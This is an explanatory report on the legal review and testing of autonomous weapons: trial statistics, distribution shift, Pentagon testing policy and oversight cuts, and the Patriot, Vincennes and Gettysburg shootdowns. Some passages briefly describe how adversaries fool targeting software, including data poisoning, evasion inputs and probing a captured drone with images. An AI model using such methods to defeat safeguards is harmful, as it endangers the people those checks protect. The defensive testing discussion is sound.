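The last row is calculated from the other two. If the chance of a mistake is *p* for each vehicle and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among *n* vehicles is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For farmland that is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent. Even if the drone recognised vehicles as well in farmland as in the desert, the heavier traffic would raise the risk from 1 per cent to 26 per cent, which a lawyer could not tell from the error rate per vehicle alone.

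The lawyer could reasonably conclude that nobody can direct the drone at a military target in farmland, and forbid its use there. She might approve it in the desert for flights of up to an hour within a set area, provided recent reconnaissance has confirmed that traffic is light.

She would also limit what the drone may attack, perhaps to the two models of launcher in the tests. Extending the approval to "lorries carrying troops" would be much riskier, even if the drone recognised lorries perfectly, because an ordinary lorry is a military target only while the army is using it, whereas a launcher is one by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a bus carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the strike.

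Neither Article 36 nor Lawand's guide contains a maximum error rate, so another lawyer might find a 1 per cent risk per flight too high, or accept a higher risk because the alternative is an artillery barrage. The approval also depends on facts the reviewing lawyer can't control. If refugees start using the desert road, the commander has to notice and keep the drone on the ground.

### Weapons that keep learning

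Engineers can train a weapon's software and freeze it before testing and legal review, so that the weapon in the field is the one the lawyer reviewed. The frozen software may still be hard to understand. Buchan warns that good test results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement", and that training data may leave out conditions the weapon will meet in battle.

A weapon that keeps learning after fielding removes that assurance. Lundgren and Wood argued that such a weapon could hardly undergo the testing required for fielding. The ICRC considers that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it works after activation. A reviewer who accepted this would have to reject the weapon for every use, because no conditions on its use could fix the defect.

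Buchan leaves more room for approval. He argues that technical experts must convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may restrict the system to defence, stable surroundings or use under direct human control, but must reject it if such restrictions are impossible or inadequate.

States and scholars also disagree about when to repeat a review. Australia's guide extends legal review across the whole life of an autonomous weapon. Buchan thinks continuous review is unnecessary and would require a new review only after a material change. Converting a program that defends a state's own networks into one that attacks the enemy's would count as a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Lawand recommends another review whenever new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects.

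Buchan's test works best when engineers make the change, because somebody then knows there is a change to assess. But a drone that adjusts its own target recognition can change without anyone knowing. Suppose it mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher when the lawyer approves it, and one in 40 after three months of learning in the field. The army may discover this only by testing the drone again or investigating a mistaken attack. Lawand's rule would then require a new review, but people may already have died.

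The army could avoid this by letting drones collect data in the field but not learn from it there. Engineers would retrain the software at home, and testers and lawyers would check each new version before any drone received it. Lawyers could review each version because it would not change in use, but the drones would adapt to the enemy more slowly.

### Who conducts reviews, and who checks them

The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article that Buchan cites, reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Two of them, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the Protocol, so at most about one in ten of its parties was known to be meeting the obligation to conduct reviews. Other countries may review weapons without saying so, and the number may have grown since 2019.

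Even for states that conduct reviews, most of the public evidence concerns procedures rather than decisions. SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm peace research institute, described the review process in the United States, New Zealand, Britain, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway and Sweden. It based these accounts on the countries' answers to a questionnaire. Such answers can show that a procedure exists, but not that reviewers are rigorous or ever refuse a weapon that their armed forces want.

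States have no duty to publish their findings. Lawand reads the Protocol as requiring them to share their review procedures with other parties, but not the results. In 2006, however, freedom-of-information laws applied to reviews in at least four countries, with exemptions for national security. A US Army lawyer had said in 2001 that most American review reports were unclassified and available to the public on request. Buchan, writing 20 years later, describes reviews as often classified or otherwise confidential.

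The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, points out that no international body oversees these reviews and that there is no agreed international standard for conducting them. Two states could examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without either having to explain its reasoning.

Governments have begun to share more about their methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a March 2025 meeting in Geneva where government experts described how their countries conduct these reviews. It was the third meeting Australia had convened on the subject. These voluntary exchanges may help lawyers learn from one another, but they don't let outsiders check whether a particular approval was sound.

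### Are reviews enough?

Australia has relied on legal reviews in arguing against new law. According to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), Australia called a sweeping ban premature and submitted papers to the UN expert group to show that existing law was sufficient. One of those papers explained how it reviews weapons.

Sanders and Copeland (2020), who favour legal reviews, say in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the traditional kind is inadequate, and want lawyers more involved while a weapon is still being studied and developed. Buchan sees the review both as a test that a weapon must pass and as a way to tell commanders how they can use a complex weapon lawfully. The case for relying on reviews therefore depends on their having better data, conditions and repeat assessments, which only some states are known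 to be attempting.

Critics object to leaving the decision with the state that wants the weapon. The group Article 36 argues that states may interpret the law narrowly and inconsistently in their reviews, and so let unacceptable technologies into use. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts all others.

The two sides are closer on unpredictable weapons than they appear, since Buchan would also have a reviewer reject a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or adequately restrict. They disagree more about whether a government lawyer will do so when working in secret on a weapon that the government has already paid for. Too few findings are open to inspection for either side to settle this. A treaty would give every party the same rule and make a rejection easier to defend. But somebody would still have to decide whether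 a particular drone was predictable enough, using the same test data that reviewers need now.

The ethical objection is harder to answer by improving the review. Article 36 requires a legal assessment, not a moral one. The campaign group is also mainly concerned about the general shift of control from people to machines, which no review of a single weapon addresses.

The Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war that the Protocol repeats, might bring ethics into a legal review. It says that established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. Lawand thinks a weapon that existing rules don't cover can fail a review on this ground. A reviewer who agreed might reject a machine that hunts people even if it never made a mistake. Buchan replies that states have not treated the clause as a separate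 test and that it only helps to interpret other rules. The United States said in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. On that reading, a machine that killed only lawful targets could pass its review, and those who think no machine should choose whom to kill would have to seek a new treaty or a change in national policy.

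## How much can testing before fielding prove?

The lawyer who approved the launcher-hunting drone for the desert relied on a test result showing that it mistook one civilian vehicle in 200 for a launcher. To rule out an error rate that high with reasonable confidence, the drone would have to classify 598 civilian vehicles without a mistake. The same statistics limit what any series of trials can prove about rare failures.

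### Counting trials without a failure

If each test trial has a chance *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A drone that fails on average once in 100 flights has an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 flights without a failure, so 20 successful flights are weak evidence that a drone fails less often than that.

By convention, testers exclude a failure rate "at 95 per cent confidence" if a weapon that bad would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of doing as well as theirs did. When there are no failures, this means that (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, which gives

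n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to exclude | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If none fail, the number of trials needed is always close to 3 divided by *p*, so a tenfold stricter standard takes about ten times as many trials. One failure raises the number needed for a 1 in 100 standard from 299 to 473. Engineers may find and fix the cause of that failure, but the fix changes the weapon, so it is debatable how far the earlier trials still count.

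Ninety-five per cent confidence also doesn't mean that the weapon is 95 per cent likely to be good enough. If an army tested 20 designs that each fail on average once in 100 flights, and required 299 flights without a failure from each, about one would pass by luck.

Armed forces rarely publish full trial counts, but live firings of expensive weapons usually number in the dozens at most. The United States ran about 20 intercept tests of its main defence against intercontinental missiles between 1999 and 2023, and several failed. Even 20 successes in 20 tests would have ruled out only failure rates above 14 per cent.

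Cheap drones are easier to test because an army can fly them with dummy warheads and reuse them. At eight one-hour flights a day, 2,995 flights would still take just over a year, and engineers would probably have rewritten the software by then.

Testers could get more data from each flight by counting vehicles instead of flights. If the drone passes 60 civilian vehicles per flight, 50 flights give it 3,000 chances to make a mistake. But the vehicles on one flight share the same light, dust and camera, so the software tends to get them right or wrong together. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of vehicles per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 435 independent ones. That is enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100, but far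 too few to rule out 1 in 1,000.

### Conditions outside the tests

The formula is valid only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose 90 per cent of the drone's attacks take place in conditions like those on the test range, and it fails in 0.1 per cent of them. In the other 10 per cent, perhaps in dust storms or farmyards, it fails 5 per cent of the time. Its true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.59 per cent, about six times what the testers measured. In a fleet that makes 2,000 attacks a year, about 12 would go wrong instead of two. More trials on the same range would not reveal this, because they would only measure the 0.1 per cent more precisely.

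The 5 per cent figure is invented, and in practice nobody would know the true one. If testers have no information about a tenth of the conditions, the drone could fail every time in those conditions without contradicting their results, and its overall failure rate would then be about 10 per cent.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. It is a particular problem for software that learns from examples, because the software learns whatever patterns happen to separate those examples. If most of the training photographs of launchers showed them on concrete, the software may have learned partly to recognise concrete. It will score well on a test range where the launchers also stand on concrete, but it may overlook launchers in a forest and report ones that aren't there in a lorry park. It may give no warning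 of these errors, because image software can assign high confidence to a picture unlike any it was trained on.

An object's use can also change while its appearance stays the same. If the enemy starts firing rockets from ordinary lorries, software that recognises the old launchers perfectly will miss the new ones. If engineers then retrain it to attack lorries, it may attack civilian ones too.

An enemy, unlike the weather, looks for a weapon's weaknesses. Once enemy crews notice that drones do badly in dust, they can drive on dirt tracks whenever possible. If that raises the share of attacks in bad conditions from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, the failure rate rises from 0.59 per cent to 2.55 per cent, even though the drone hasn't changed. The crews can do this without understanding the software, just by noticing which convoys the drones miss. An enemy who captures a drone can find weaknesses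 faster, by showing its software thousands of pictures until it misidentifies some of them.

An average failure rate is of limited use against a capable opponent, who will try to make the weapon operate mostly in the conditions where it performs worst. Testers would need to find those conditions and then measure how the weapon performs in them.

### What other methods add

Engineers can use simulation when live trials are scarce. A computer can fly the drone's software over thousands of artificial landscapes in a night, and through storms and near-collisions too dangerous to stage. Thirty thousand runs without a failure would satisfy the formula for a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but only in the simulated world. If the simulator draws dust as a grey haze, and real dust looks different to an infrared camera, all 30,000 runs contain the same mistake. Engineers validate a simulator by repeating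 live trials inside it and comparing the results. The number of live trials limits how closely they can check it, and comparing 20 flights is unlikely to reveal an error that changes the result of only 1 flight in 1,000.

Combinatorial testing covers a wide variety of conditions with few tests. Testers can't try all the million-odd combinations of 20 on-off conditions, but eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every possible pair of settings, such as rain with jamming or dusk with a damaged lens. This works if failures come from a few conditions acting together, as faults in ordinary software often do, and if a bad combination fails every time testers try it. If the drone misidentifies one vehicle in 50 in rain with jamming, a single attempt will miss the problem 98 per cent of the time. The eight tests are therefore good for finding gross faults but provide almost no information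 about failure rates.

Bayesian methods let testers start with an estimate based on the developer's trials, simulations or an earlier model of the weapon, and update it after each new trial. If the older evidence is worth 200 trials without a failure, testers need only about 100 more, instead of about 300, to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100. Running fewer trials is justified only if the older evidence concerns essentially the same weapon in the same conditions. Otherwise, the testers are assuming that the weapon would have passed the other 200 trials.

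A sequential design saves trials by letting testers examine results as they arrive and stop according to a rule they fixed in advance. A drone that fails on one flight in ten has a 90 per cent chance of failing at least once in its first 22 flights, so the army can send it back to the factory early. The design saves far fewer trials when the drone is good, because 50 flights cannot provide strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 under any stopping rule. Testers who abandon the rule and stop whenever the results look favourable will pass too many bad weapons.

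In formal verification, engineers write a requirement in mathematical language and prove that the code meets it for every input within a stated range. For example, they could prove that the drone's software never sends a firing command while its calculated position is outside the search area, which no number of test flights could establish. But the proof doesn't show that the calculated position is correct, and an enemy can make it wrong by transmitting false satellite signals. Engineers also can't prove in this way that the software will recognise a rocket launcher in a grainy picture, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what one looks like.

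Run-time limits reduce the harm from failures that testing has missed. If the drone flew over farmland for ten minutes instead of an hour, passing ten civilian vehicles instead of 60, its chance of making at least one mistake would fall from 70 per cent to 18 per cent. Engineers can also add a monitor that stops an attack when the camera picture looks unlike the training data. The time limit needs little more than a working clock, but the monitor is more software to test, and an enemy might set it off deliberately to keep the drones from attacking.

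Red teaming most directly addresses an enemy who adapts. Testers play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail, using decoys, paint, jamming or a copy of its software. An attack that works proves the weapon has a weakness, but failing to find one proves much less, because the team may have lacked time or imagination. The results also can't give a failure rate for the weapon, because the team picks its attacks rather than drawing them at random.

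A sensible test programme for the drone would combine several of these methods. Engineers could prove that the software respects the search area, use simulation to find the conditions where it does worst, and fly most of the live tests under those conditions. The red team could then try to defeat the finished version. The estimate would be much better than one from a few dozen flights alone, but it would still depend on judgements about the simulator, the older data and the enemy.

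### What the Pentagon's testing manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the US military must test autonomous and AI-enabled systems before and after fielding. It covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does.

The most concrete rules in the manual concern data. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on a second, and check it on a third that they share with the testers. The testers must also keep a separate set that shares no examples with the other three and that the developers never see. Without this set, developers could adjust the model, deliberately or not, until it passed the known test. The withheld set must represent real operations and include examples that differ from the training data, so it can expose some distribution shift, but only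 the kinds the testers thought to include.

Testers must examine the model inside the complete weapon as well, because shrinking a model to fit a drone's small computer, for instance, can change how it behaves. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a single module may not reflect how the whole system performs in operations. Tests must also include the people who use the weapon, to assess whether they can predict what it will do and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected.

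Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself. These attacks include data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from, and evasion, which feeds it misleading inputs during use. Programme managers must also plan how to monitor the weapon after fielding and decide in advance what changes will trigger new tests.

Some of these duties exist because a company builds a military system and a separate agency tests it. According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), this separation makes many of the methods AI researchers have developed inadequate for defence programmes. A tester who has no right to see the training data cannot use a method that requires it. The manual therefore has testers help shape contracts so that they get access to the data, models and training methods.

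The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI. The department plans to add both once test procedures mature. The directive still requires realistic tests of a weapon that uses such software, but testers have no approved procedure for testing the software itself.

Even for the software it covers, the manual sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum failure rate. The military services' own test agencies must define what counts as adequate testing and base the amount on an assessment of risk. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match real operating conditions. This flexibility is reasonable, since a number that suited a ship's gun would make little sense for a torpedo. But one agency could stop after 30 flights and another after 3,000, and both could have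 followed the manual.

Guidebooks give more detailed advice. Manuals set out what is required and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) in September. Both cover developmental testing, the earlier stage at which engineers look for faults in the design. Such test guidance is generally not binding, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, notes in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

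### The December 2025 audit

GAO compared the Pentagon's general testing policies, which cover weapons with and without AI, to the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in short, repeated cycles, and keep asking users for feedback. They also use digital twins, virtual copies of a product that let engineers try changes before building them.

The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment contained some of these practices. The policies for major weapons, and for a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, largely lacked them, and those two routes account for most of the department's spending on weapons. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that the rejected one called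 for the Navy's test plans to include agreements on continuous feedback from users. By August 2026 the department had carried out none of the 13, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) opposing the department's recent changes to testing.

The audit was mainly about speed, and GAO did not examine whether tests miss dangerous faults in autonomous weapons. Its finding about late involvement still matters for these weapons, because testers who join after the department has signed the contract may discover that nobody secured access to the training data, or may find a serious fault when it is already expensive to fix. GAO observes that programmes often blame testing for delays caused by over-optimistic plans, which the tests only exposed.

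In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes to speed up weapons purchases. His memorandum called for better test facilities, simpler test requirements and less oversight of testing. GAO had already sent the department a draft of its report and did not assess what the order would do.

### The office that checks the tests

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. According to Senator Warren's letter, it did so in response to scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The military services plan and run the tests, but DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes, judges whether the tests were adequate, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. DOT&E also wrote the 2024 manual.

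On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. A second layer of testers can, in principle, duplicate work and cause delays. But according to Senator Warren's letter, as of May 2026 the department had supplied no analysis to justify the cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project, had helped to trigger the decision.

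Sources disagree about how large the Pentagon's testing office was before its 2025 reorganization. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a staff of 82 civilians and 12 military members. The office has since regained some of the civilian posts it lost. The posts listed in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026.

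The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell as well, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. GAO's figures show about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. That change understates the loss, because the office also lost contractors and specialists. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months, because the order had stopped work on the contract for managing that data.

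The same staff said that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They know the work well but have an interest in a larger office. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, and it found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting director wrote that the office had continued its mission to ensure adequate testing.

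The money has followed a different path from the staff. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) puts the budget cut at nearly 80 per cent, but no such drop appears in what Congress provided for 2026. The official figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department:

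| Budget line (millions of dollars) | 2025, spent | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire testing | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The 2027 request would cut the independent test office's total budget by two-thirds, while the department's overall budget for research, development and testing would grow from $210 billion to $344 billion. Funding for live-fire testing, which for AI-enabled weapons includes data poisoning, evasion and other attacks on the software under the 2024 manual, would fall by 90 per cent. The services have their own test budgets, so these trials would not necessarily stop, but the independent office would have far less money to check whether the services had done them well.

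In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described the bill's prospects as uncertain. Judging performance against an adaptive enemy is about the hardest task in testing, and it requires the kind of specialists the office has been losing. According to Breaking Defense, its staff already lack expertise in electronic warfare. That expertise matters because jamming is one of the main reasons for making a weapon autonomous.

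Outsiders have also lost their best source on how much testing weapons receive. In summer 2026 the department removed DOT&E's annual reports from public view, including reports that had been online for years. Defense News reported an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. That risk is plausible, although the reports were already unclassified and others had copies. POGO, a watchdog group that republished them, found that the files were still on the department's website in mid-August and only the links were gone. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, but if future reports stay behind a login, the public will have no regular way to find out how many trials a new autonomous weapon went through.

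## What happened when approved systems met real battle?

The best public evidence on how highly automated weapons fail in combat comes from accident inquiries, because investigators can demand recordings and question crews. The fullest inquiries cover the Patriot missile system in 2003 and two US Navy cruisers, the Vincennes in 1988 and the Gettysburg in 2024. The relevant questions in each case are which rules and tests applied, whether people followed them, what went wrong, and whether a better review would probably have caught the problem.

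None of these cases tests the directive's senior review. The Vincennes and Patriot incidents happened before that review existed, and the Gettysburg's missiles would normally be exempt because they defend a crewed ship.

### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control station with a small crew. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon.

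During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles, its main targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy system.

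The first loss came in the early hours of 23 March, when a Patriot radar picked up a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

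The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. But those rules relied on the computer's classification. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many models available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted type of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes.

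The battery's communications equipment had also not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that the machine operated without human control.) If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

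On 24 March a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot responded by attacking the Patriot's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Patriot launched nothing, so a count of mistaken Patriot launches would omit this incident, even though the system's error led the pilot to attack his own side.

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed on 2 April. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

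Electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic-missile track on the radar. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare, but in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile flew towards the false target, switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

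Accounts differ on whether the soldiers broke the rules. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary said that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gave no more detail. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers that criticism hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be true if the procedures required checks that the training discouraged.

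The inquiry's findings took more than 20 months to appear, according to a 2004 article by Thomas Ricks in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures. Patriot crews were already familiar with false tracks by then. Another article in the database quotes a witness who was in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!"

### Why crews trusted the Patriot

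The Army was more cautious at first. Hawley writes that engineers took the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Early studies suggested that this logic could not handle the more ambiguous traffic at lower altitudes. When the Army fielded the Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to keep up with Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system, then reduced operator training and the experience level of its crews. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but his warning had no effect. Twelve years later, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

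Hawley's account calls for some caution because he is describing his own ignored warning. But the British board and the Defense Science Board both criticised the same habit of trusting the system. The Defense Science Board added that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that it was "puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

Trusting the Patriot system's alarms was much riskier in Iraq than it would have been in a nuclear war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had identified all nine missiles and misclassified only one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so about four in five alarms would have been wrong. In a nuclear attack, with hardly any friendly aircraft nearby, alarms from the same software with the same error rate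 would nearly always be right.

Testers could not have measured the risk of a shootdown directly. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 61,000 test flights without a failure. But the faults behind the shootdowns were much more common. IFF often failed in exercises, and false tracks appeared repeatedly. Testers could have learned how crews handled such faults by staging them with several batteries and many friendly aircraft. But in one round of operational testing they had only one flight simulator, so they could test only one battery at a time.

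A better review would therefore probably have caught the Patriot's main weaknesses, but only if it had examined the decision to rely on automatic mode. The Army's guidance was sound in 1984, and that decision came after the weapon had been in service for years. Even the current directive's rule on modifications might not have covered the change, because the Patriot had an automatic mode from the start.

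There was also a requirement for "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley writes that nobody ever defined it clearly. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met as long as there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

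The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a fast, complex machine that is nearly always right. The Army changed its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

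### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In the Patriot cases, crews trusted a machine that was wrong. Aboard the Vincennes, the machine was largely right and the crew misread it.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles against them, but the captain made the decision to fire.

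Investigators recovered the ship's data tapes. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows how far the recorded data differed from what the ship reported afterwards:

| | Recorded by the ship's computer | Reported by the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude when the first missile left | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
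| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | No military code | A code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

The mistake began with the IFF reading. A sailor had aimed his query at the area around the airport, and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He reported the airliner as an F-14, and the crew continued to identify it as one.

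Another sailor, who was responsible for updating the team on the aircraft, then began calling out that it was descending and speeding up, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. A third sailor later testified that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, and that he couldn't get the figure out of his mind.

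The crew had chances to stop. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the Sides, an American frigate nearby, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and at least one of his crew thought it was an Iranian pilgrim flight.

The inquiry found that the Vincennes was in satisfactory condition, that its crew was adequately trained and that the captain had applied the rules of engagement correctly. The Navy had revised those rules after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark in 1987, and under the revised rules captains were not to wait for an enemy to shoot first. By the inquiry's findings, following the rules did not prevent the deaths of 290 civilians.

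Investigators also wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis computer's data. Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but it could not identify the type of aircraft, so the finding is not an argument for letting the system decide whether to fire.

A better review would probably have caught part of the problem. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. A realistic exercise with gunboats on the surface and airliners overhead might have exposed that and the weakness in the IFF equipment. A crew's fear and expectation of an attack are harder to reproduce in an exercise. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, it planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

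The tapes deserve more weight than the testimony or the early official statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs first told the public the airliner was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. All three claims were wrong. The admiral who led the inquiry came from the staff of the command responsible for the operation, so the inquiry's judgements on blame are less independent than its data.

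### USS Gettysburg

IFF failed again in the Red Sea in December 2024. The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi forces. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

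Investigators found that the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

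An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it is hostile. The aircraft's transponder may be broken, as the Tornado's was, or the ship's own equipment may be faulty. The sailors on duty in the Gettysburg did not know their IFF was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

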